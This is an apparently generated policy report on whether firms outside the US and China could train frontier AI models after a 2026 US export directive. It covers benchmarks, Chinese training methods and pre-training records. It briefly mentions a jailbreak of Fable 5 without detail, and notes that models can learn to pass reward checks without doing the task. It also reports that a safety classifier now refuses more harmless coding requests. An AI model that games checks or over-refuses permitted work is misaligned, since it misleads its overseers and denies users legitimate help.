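# Non-US companies with the organisational capacity to train frontier AI, and what they would need to scale

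## What training a frontier model asks of an organisation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability of its date. Firms in the United States and China make nearly all of them, and much of the rest of the world rents the American ones over the internet. Since the summer of 2026, governments in Europe and Canada have worried that the US government could end that access, and some politicians want a local company to train a replacement. Whether one could depends on what the work involves and who has shown they can do it.

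### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

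The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws, though it is not a neutral judge of that. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 1 July 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 returned first to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

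The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Three of the department's advisory opinions had held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued. If Commerce keeps to its new reading after this episode, it can send the same letter to any American developer.

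Allies got no special treatment. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", and that Brussels had to take its case to the White House because Anthropic could not decide the matter. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, said the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. French politicians called for faster backing of Mistral, the Paris developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told a German government summit that the next generation of American and Chinese models would not reach Europe at all, according to Krone's *KI als Kriegswaffe?*. His company sells the alternative, so his prediction deserves some scepticism.

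Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, disputes the alarm. He argues that the shutoff was a hasty response to a security scare, made with the only tool the administration had, and that a White House intent on coercing allies could do so in ways less damaging to itself. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital or ministry that loses a system overnight is harmed whatever the motive. Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official made guaranteed access his first request in Washington and did not get it.

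This explains the interest in a national frontier project, a state-backed effort by one or more countries to train a frontier model under their own control. The host firm is the company whose staff, systems and legal structure would be used to carry it out. Controlling a model's training is much harder than controlling its use. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most states can control where a model runs, which data it is given and who governs it, perhaps by using a model someone else has published, but that only a handful can train models at the leaders' pace. Even if they are right about the average state, it still matters whether a few firms could be exceptions.

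### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

Staff first collect text, code and images. They remove duplicates, spam and copies of the questions they will later use to test the model, and decide how much of each kind of data to use. They also use existing models to write new training material. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it can greatly improve a weak model for little money.

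Next come small experiments, where most of the research happens. To test an idea for a better network design, a researcher compares two small models that differ only in that design. A gain at small size may vanish at large size, so the team repeats the comparison at several sizes and fits a curve, commonly of the form L = L₀ + a·C^(−b). Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, C is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP), and L₀, a and b are constants that the team estimates from the small runs. Extending the curve gives a forecast for a run hundreds of times larger. A record of accurate forecasts lets a team commit a whole cluster to one design, a decision that would otherwise be an expensive guess.

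Pre-training is the large run, usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. Training from scratch means starting from random weights rather than from another developer's model. For common model designs, the number of operations needed is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the efficiency Meta reported, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 16,000 of the Nvidia chips Meta used for about seven months. Chips, cables and power supplies fail throughout such a run, and engineers must find each fault and restart from a saved copy without corrupting the model. Cluster integration, the work of making thousands of chips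 and their network, storage, power and software run as one machine for weeks, is a separate skill.

A pretrained model can continue a text but does little else reliably. It learns to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools during post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining. Post-training relies mainly on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards the good attempts. The organisation needs a large stock of tasks with reliable checks, and people who notice when the model has learned to pass a check without doing the task.

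Developers evaluate models throughout this work, and do more of it near release. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff between teams to double the number working on its safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards.

The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for customers quickly and cheaply enough to sell, and monitoring how they use it. In the June episode, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller system that screens requests) within about two weeks of the letter. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. A host firm would need people who can do that on short notice.

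The final run therefore uses only part of a laboratory's compute. In an invented but plausible example, a team tries 300 ideas at a thousandth of the final run's compute each, retests the best 20 at a fiftieth each, and holds two rehearsals at a fifth each. Together these use 1.1 times as much compute as the final run. Post-training, generating data, abandoned runs and serving need more still. A government that sized its cluster for the final run alone, because that is the figure people publish, would leave its researchers without enough compute for the experiments that determine how to do that run.

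### Organisational capacity

Organisational capacity here means the proven ability to carry out all of these steps repeatedly. One good model can come from luck, from building on another developer's work, or from a few people who have since left. These are much less likely to explain a series of models, each better than the last by about as much as its makers expected.

Owning chips does not make a company able to train a frontier model, since a data centre operator can rent out every chip it has and never train one. Chips are certainly a constraint outside the United States and China, which control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Money is not enough either. In early June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package aimed at an estimated €422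 billion of investment over a decade in semiconductors, data centres, cloud, AI and open-source software, though its financing is still unsettled. Even with full funding, Europe could buy machines and buildings faster than it could assemble a team that has worked through a failed training run together.

Sales are weak evidence too, since a firm can do good business selling products built on another company's model. Talent is not sufficient either. A frontier laboratory also needs enough chips for its researchers to test their ideas, and engineers who can keep a large training run going. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design beneath today's language models. But in April 2026 Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, judged that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with OpenAI,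 Anthropic and Google, which had spent billions on talent, chips and data centres.

Outsiders can check a published model's scores, read the technical report, and examine the weights if the developer has released them. They cannot see the failed runs or the forecasts, so any judgement of a firm's capacity rests partly on inference.

### What counts as "frontier"

People measure the frontier by capability score, training compute, or months behind the leader, and a firm's standing can change depending on which measure they use.

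A capability score ranks models by their results on a set of tests. It comes closest to what users care about, but it depends on which tests are chosen, and a developer can raise it by distillation without learning to pre-train a model.

Training compute can serve as a clear legal threshold, which California's Senate Bill 53 sets at 10²⁶ operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses that threshold to decide which places host a frontier developer. Based on published third-party estimates as at 30 July 2026, it places both Mistral and Cohere below the threshold and calls France and Canada boundary cases. But the threshold is fixed, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. A firm that crosses 10²⁶ some years from now may therefore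 meet the statutory threshold while remaining far behind. A developer with efficient methods might also do well without reaching it.

The gap between AI developers can be measured by how many months ago the leader had the follower's current capability, but an average in months can hide a much longer lag on the hardest work. A Mozilla report of September 2026 put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weights competitors (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weights model of July 2026, on 41 tests built on flaws in a browser engine. It gained full control in none of them, while the most capable closed models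 averaged twenty. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a somewhat smaller gap. The count can also understate the gap when a developer keeps its most capable version from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

A government that fears losing access to frontier models has to judge whether a model is at the frontier by its capability, since that is what the government would lose. Compute is better used as evidence that a firm has managed a very large training run. Targets are most naturally set in months behind the frontier. A fast follower aims to stay a fixed number of months behind, which costs much less than leading and may be enough.

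### What counts as a non-US firm

A firm's nationality could mean where it has its headquarters, who owns it, where it trains its models, or whose government can give it orders. These are the same country for most companies, but not for Google DeepMind. Its headquarters are in London, so if headquarters decided nationality, Britain would have one of the world's leading developers. But Google's American parent, Alphabet, owns DeepMind, which trains its models on Google's chips in Google's data centres. If Lutnick had sent Alphabet a letter on the terms he set for Anthropic, DeepMind's British researchers would have needed an American licence to use models they had helped to build. Britain therefore cannot rely on DeepMind if Washington restricts access to American models, though DeepMind is a large part of why London has people with experience of training frontier models.

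American regulators already consider more than where a company has its headquarters. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips, describing the rule as a way to stop foreign firms from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, so an Alphabet subsidiary in Singapore can use the exception but a Singaporean company cannot.

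Mistral, by contrast, has its headquarters in Paris and no American parent, so no letter from Commerce could withdraw its models as Lutnick's withdrew Fable 5. But it trains on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia and American venture funds hold shares in it. Minority shareholders are a modest worry, since they can press a company but cannot license its exports. A sale to an American company would be more serious; DeepMind was an independent British start-up until Google bought it in 2014. Mistral's reliance on Nvidia chips is also harder to dismiss. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the November rule puts obligations on whoever possesses the hardware after export, including data centre operators outside the United States, and lets the bureau notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular items. The rule mainly targets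 computing power for Chinese firms, and France is not on the list of five countries, though the bureau has said it may add others.

A non-US company can sensibly be defined as one that has its headquarters and ultimate parent outside the United States and could keep running and improving its own models if the US government objected. Requiring independence from American chips would be stricter, and almost no company outside China comes close to meeting that requirement.

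### The candidates

These firms come up most often. The list includes Chinese developers because they have come closest to the American leaders, though a government outside China is unlikely to choose one as its host.

- Mistral AI, France: publishes open-weights models and sells independence from American suppliers; ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led its September 2025 funding round.
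- Cohere, Canada: sells models to businesses and governments, with $600 million in future financing committed by Germany's Schwarz Group.
- Aleph Alpha, Germany: part-owned by Schwarz, and Cohere's partner since April 2026.
- G42, United Arab Emirates: invests heavily in data centres and computing power.
- LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, South Korea: entrants in the government's programme to build a national model.
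- Sakana AI, Japan: founded in Tokyo by former Google researchers.
- AI21 Labs, Israel: a language-model developer that was reportedly exploring its strategic options in April 2026.
- Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, China: makers of the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi open-weights models.

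## How close non-US developers have come, and why the Chinese ones are nearest

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, runs the same tests on most new models and combines the results into one score, its Intelligence Index. The table gives scores on version 5 of the index, introduced on 27 October 2026. Most come from *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weights models, on 21 November. The table also includes Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on 28 October, as a US model for comparison. Its score comes from *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, a site that republishes the index. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on any one token.

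| Developer | Country | Model | Score (version 5) | Parameters, total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | undisclosed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 35 | 774 billion / 50 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 33 | 552 billion / 16 billion |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 753 billion / 40 billion |
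| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 1 trillion / 42 billion |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 | 560 billion / 25 billion |
| Mistral | France | Large 4 | 26 | 1.1 trillion / 52 billion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 billion |
| Institute of Foundation Models | UAE | K2 Horizon | 18 | 375 billion / 23 billion |
| Cohere | Canada | Command A+ | 6 (version inferred) | undisclosed here / 25 billion |

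Moonshot is far ahead of every other developer outside the United States but 13 points behind Google. Mistral has the best model from outside the United States and China, four points below a cluster of models from Chinese firms. The Emirati model comes from a research institute at an Abu Dhabi university, not from G42. It ties with Beam 1.0, from the American start-up Reflection.

Alibaba's row understates how close it has come, because the comparison omits its largest open model, a Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, from Artificial Analysis, gives that model 318 on a separate scale, the Progress Index. Xiaomi scores 321 and Z.ai 323, so Alibaba probably belongs in the cluster around 30 in the table. Neither list includes a model from any of the three South Korean entrants. Both lists are selections, so the Korean models may have scores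 too low to appear.

Cohere's score of 6 also needs caution, because Artificial Analysis' *Cohere* doesn't give the version of the tests. It is probably version 5, given how low the score is. The same model, Command A+, scored 37 at its launch in May, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). The score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests, not because the model got worse. In May, Command A+ was the best model at not making up answers, avoiding them 86% of the time, but it got only 9% of the questions right. A model that declines when it doesn't know is useful to a bank but does little for a government that wants a replacement for Claude.

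The order stayed fairly stable between versions. In October, on version 4.3.2, Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral’s new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* listed Mistral Large 4 at 38, Kimi K3 at 44, GLM-5.3 at 45, MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Xiaomi was one point ahead of Z.ai then and is two points behind now, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

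The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as primarily English, so a model's skill in Arabic or French adds almost nothing to its score.

### The lag in months

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weights models with closed American ones. Chinese firms made all twelve large open models on the Progress Index list, so these estimates in effect measure how far China trails the US. They may slightly overstate the lag, because some Chinese developers, including Alibaba, keep certain models closed.

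Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, from August 2025 to April 2026, so the four-month figure understates the gap. A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the best model is now. For example, in June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index at the time, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, while Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

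The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, either deliberately or because the questions leak into their training data, so the private figure is the better guide to what a user would notice. The analysis rests on only about 110 data points, however.

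*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, looks only at hacking ability and finds that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On longer simulated attacks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have underrated them a little. It also warned that followers might not repeat the unusually large jumps American models made in April.

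Nobody has published a comparable figure for Mistral, but the October scores allow a rough estimate. Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 that month, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 44 on the same version. Mistral was therefore at least three months behind Moonshot. If Moonshot was about four months behind the Americans, Mistral was at least seven months behind them.

A training-compute threshold is a poor test of which developers are capable. The August study by Schwab and colleagues puts Mistral and Cohere below the frontier with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is sensible for the study's use of it, which is to show which governments could regulate a model at the point where its developer trains it. But every Chinese model for which Epoch AI gives an estimate also falls below it, and so does GPT-5, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, a figure Epoch marks as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi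 K2.5, released in January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of GPT-5's total. It scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150, less than six months after GPT-5 came out.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At the time, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. A week later, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking skills, with much less favourable results.

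The starkest result was that Kimi K3 completed none of the browser-engine exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading its memory. With that credit, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weights model a month earlier.

The testers also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about twenty machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps. They think this would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two strongest closed models finished the attack six and seven times.

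The safeguards missing from the American models are not the only reason to treat the results with caution. The test network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run on Kimi K3, so its overall cyber rating is based on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error. Still, these limitations don't easily explain a gap as large as the one on full exploits, and a government worried about cyber defence would care more about that gap than about an average of general tests.

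### How the Chinese developers learned to do it

DeepSeek has the clearest public record of the three functions, pre-training, post-training and running a large cluster. Its technical report on V3, from December 2024, describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design is a mixture of experts: the developer splits much of the network into many small sub-networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The usual estimate of training compute then counts only the active parameters:

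6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The run would have needed eighteen times as much compute if all 671 billion parameters had been active. The large Chinese models in the table and Mistral Large 4 all reduce compute in the same way, by activating only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones, and compressed the data a model stores about the text it has already read. The run took 2,048 Nvidia chips about eight weeks. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and stated that this excluded all earlier research and experiments. Many newspapers did not mention the exclusion. In January 2025 the company released R1, the same base model after extensive reinforcement learning, which matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model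 on several tests.

Moonshot scaled up Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of data, and reported that it reached the same quality as the standard method with about half the computation. In 2025 Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba has done more with small models. Willison (2026) noted in August that its 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 came within a point of Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, on the version of the index then in use.

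Chinese models can also be cheaper to run. The British institute estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far than Claude. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's revenue. By contrast, they say, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

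The US barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China in October 2022. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had already bought about 10,000 of the previous generation, and DeepSeek's engineers learned to run a large cluster on them. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version with slower links between chips, until the US banned that too in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and arranged the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them. The shortage pushed Chinese engineers towards efficiency, but its effect is easy to overstate, since all five firms began with American chips or could rent them. Some Chinese companies have rented computing power in other countries, a practice the November 2026 rule targets. An unnamed US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a new model on banned Nvidia chips.

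None of these firms had to fund its training by selling models. High-Flyer's trading profits paid for DeepSeek's first years. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion at the time) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years from 2025, and also bought a stake of roughly a third in Moonshot. Xiaomi could draw on its sales of phones and electric cars. Z.ai had no such parent, and its 2024 loss was nearly ten times its revenue. Venture investors and city governments covered the difference until it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

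Chinese developers also benefit from limited foreign competition at home. Chinese rules require public chatbots to register and pass a security review, OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, and Anthropic has refused Chinese-owned customers since 2025. A Chinese bank that wants a language model therefore has few suppliers to choose from, nearly all of them Chinese. These suppliers charge very little, so the protection has brought them users more than profits.

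**People.** In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory and trained a 130-billion-parameter model in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in the United States and returned to China.

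Staff also move between the firms. Xiaomi's first MiMo model, in April 2025, had 7 billion parameters. The company hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, to lead the effort, and within eighteen months it had one of the best open models in the world. This is the most encouraging case for a latecomer. Xiaomi could read its rivals' published methods, pay for the chips, and recruit someone who had already worked on such models. As early as November 2025, CAISI saw more Chinese companies reaching the domestic frontier.

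The Chinese government supports AI developers, but its contribution to any particular model is hard to determine. City governments own stakes in Z.ai and hand out vouchers for computing time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Xiaomi's, Lei Jun, attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025. But DeepSeek developed inside a hedge fund with little official attention, and the state took an interest after it had succeeded. Ties to the state can also lead to foreign restrictions. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military, which the company denies.

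### The accusation of distillation

American developers say part of this progress was copied. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

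DeepSeek responded to the accusations when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on a great deal of web text, some of it written by other AI systems. Chinese officials have called the American accusations groundless. Outsiders cannot check either side's claims because OpenAI and Anthropic hold the account logs and the Chinese firms hold the training data.

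Anthropic's figures limit how much copying could explain. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, less than 0.05% of the tokens Kimi K2 was pre-trained on. Distillation on that scale cannot have taught Moonshot to pre-train a model or keep a cluster running, but 3.4 million good examples could help a great deal with post-training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason.

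Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 is oddly weak at exploits, a possibility The Decoder raised in a headline. This is plausible because closed models with their safeguards on mostly refuse to write exploits, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from. There are simpler explanations, such as Moonshot not having trained K3 for the task.

### What a firm in France, Canada or the UAE could reproduce

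The methods are the easiest part, since the Chinese firms published most of them, but using them well is harder. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral trained from scratch, is about the size of Xiaomi's best model and built on the same principle. In October, though, each task on the index cost $1.13 with Mistral's model at list price and $0.13 with Xiaomi's. Mistral's model also used 200 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with a median of 81 million.

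French and Canadian firms can legally buy better chips than Chinese firms can, and in quantity, as long as the US government allows it. G42, in the UAE, also gets them, but under American licences. While this access lasts, firms in all three countries start ahead of where DeepSeek was in 2023.

Abu Dhabi's state funds could provide long-term funding as Alibaba does. France has no internet company with a cloud business and tens of billions to spend. Mistral said its latest funding round, at €3 billion, was the largest any European technology company had raised, but Alibaba's pledge was more than ten times that. Cohere has less money than Mistral.

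The French and Canadian governments are unlikely to deliberately copy China's closed home market. Mistral has to compete with Claude and Gemini even in Paris, but banning those models would hurt every French company that uses them. Another directive like the one in June would close the French and Canadian markets anyway, though by then it would be late to start training a replacement.

These firms can distil only some models. American developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, and a state-backed project would find it hard to ignore those terms. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation, so a French firm could train on R1's outputs without breaking any contract, if its government accepted the use of a Chinese model.

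China's number of AI firms is the hardest of its advantages for other countries to reproduce. Xiaomi could hire from DeepSeek because China had half a dozen teams that had already trained large models. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and London and Paris still have people like them, but most work for American companies at American salaries. Cohere can recruit in Toronto and Montreal under similar conditions. The UAE has to recruit nearly all of its senior researchers from abroad and persuade them to stay.

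## Pre-training from scratch outside the United States and China

Around a dozen organisations outside the United States and China say they have trained a large language model from scratch. The largest of these runs used more than ten times as much computation as the smallest, and several of the organisations had previously built on another developer's weights. So "trained from scratch" needs a definition before it can be used to judge which of them could host a national frontier project.

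### What pre-training capacity is

A firm has pre-training capacity if its own staff can start from random weights and produce a base model (the raw model, before post-training) that the firm would choose to build on rather than the best open weights. This excludes the many groups that can pre-train only a weak model. The staff must also be able to do it again at a larger size. They have to select and clean the data, settle the design through their own small experiments and keep the run going, but the firm can rent the chips.

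Continued pre-training means training another developer's model on more text, often in a language the original developer neglected. Inception, the model-building arm of the Emirati group G42, made a 70-billion-parameter Arabic model in 2024 by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2. SK Telecom built A.X 4.0, released in 2025, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. When the Japanese retailer Rakuten published a model of about 700 billion parameters in 2026, users found DeepSeek V3 named in its configuration file. Such models can be cheap and useful, but the original developer did most of the computation and made all of the early decisions, so they are little evidence of whether the firm could have trained them from scratch. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a comparatively small set of examples, is even weaker evidence.

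A firm that copies a published architecture still has to carry out the whole training run. Architectures take a few pages to describe, and the best developers copy them freely. People who examined the files of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 found a design almost identical to DeepSeek V3's, and Moonshot had based Kimi K2 on the same design. Copying saves a firm some experiments, but a firm that has only copied has not shown that it can choose a design for itself.

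Some models fall in between. In 2023, the Korean start-up Upstage built SOLAR 10.7B by duplicating some of Mistral 7B's layers to make a deeper network, then training the result further. Nobody had published a model of that size and shape before, but it counts as continued training under the definition above because its weights were not random at the start.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model should normally become the legal provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is a sensible way to decide who is legally responsible for a model, but it is too lenient as a test of organisational capacity. A firm could modify a Chinese model using 40% of its original training compute and become a provider without having faced the decisions behind the original run.

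Outsiders can sometimes check whether a model was trained from scratch. In January 2026 the head of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, said that Upstage had derived its new Solar Open model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, citing certain layers that looked almost the same in both. Upstage publicly showed its training logs and saved intermediate copies of the model, and he apologised. He had compared normalisation layers, whose values are positive and cluster closely together in most models, so even unrelated models look similar on that measure. Logs and intermediate copies are the best evidence available, because a firm that had started from another's weights would find them hard to fake.

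Mistral gives outsiders less to examine. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quoted its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Since late October 2026, anyone has at least been able to download the weights of Large 4 and compare them with those of other open models.

### K2 Think

The hardest case for the definition is Abu Dhabi, where three groups make language models. Inception belongs to G42. The Institute of Foundation Models belongs to a university, MBZUAI. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is a government research centre. People often credit all three groups' work to G42.

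In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and presented it as an Emirati rival to much larger American and Chinese systems. The university's researchers built it by post-training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so it is evidence that they can post-train a model, but not that they can pre-train one. K2 Think would probably also fail the European test, which sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be equivalent to up to 6 trillion tokens of further training, and the work on K2 Think was almost certainly far smaller.

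However, the institute already knew how to pre-train models. In 2024 it had trained a 65-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens and published the data and intermediate checkpoints. A year later it still preferred Alibaba's Qwen base model to its own, presumably because Qwen had been trained on more than ten times as much text and was better.

In December 2025 the institute released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter base model trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, and in January 2026 it built the second version of K2 Think on it. The institute now appears to meet the definition. However, its motive for using its own base is in doubt, because an Emirati institution that advertises a sovereign model has reasons to do so even when a Chinese base is better. Its later K2 Horizon still trailed an Alibaba model with only 27 billion parameters on Artificial Analysis' November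 index. The institute has shown that it can carry out a pre-training run, but it is less clear whether customers with a free choice would want the resulting model.

G42 has none of this capacity itself. Inception's own record is the Jais series of Arabic models, including Jais 2, a 70-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch with MBZUAI and the American chipmaker Cerebras in 2025. If Abu Dhabi chose G42 as its host firm, it would have to move MBZUAI's researchers into the company or contract for their work.

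### The record, firm by firm

The table lists each developer's largest from-scratch run for which it has published useful figures. Where a developer gives the number of tokens but no compute, the estimate uses the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. Mistral's launch post gives the chips for Large 4, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* gives the duration. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

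| Developer | Model and date | Parameters (total / active) | Tokens | Chips | Duration | Compute (operations) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Large 4, Oct 2026 | 1.05 trillion / 49 billion | – | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | about 2 months | 1–2 × 10²⁵, estimated | Mistral; Clubic |
| Cohere, Canada | Command A, Mar 2025 | 111 billion | – | – | – | – | technical report |
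| Aleph Alpha, Germany | Luminous Supreme, 2022 | 70 billion | – | – | – | – | model card |
| Inception (G42), UAE | Jais 2, Dec 2025 | 70 billion | – | Cerebras | – | – | model card |
| MBZUAI, UAE | K2-V2, Dec 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | – | – | 5.0 × 10²⁴, estimated | technical report |
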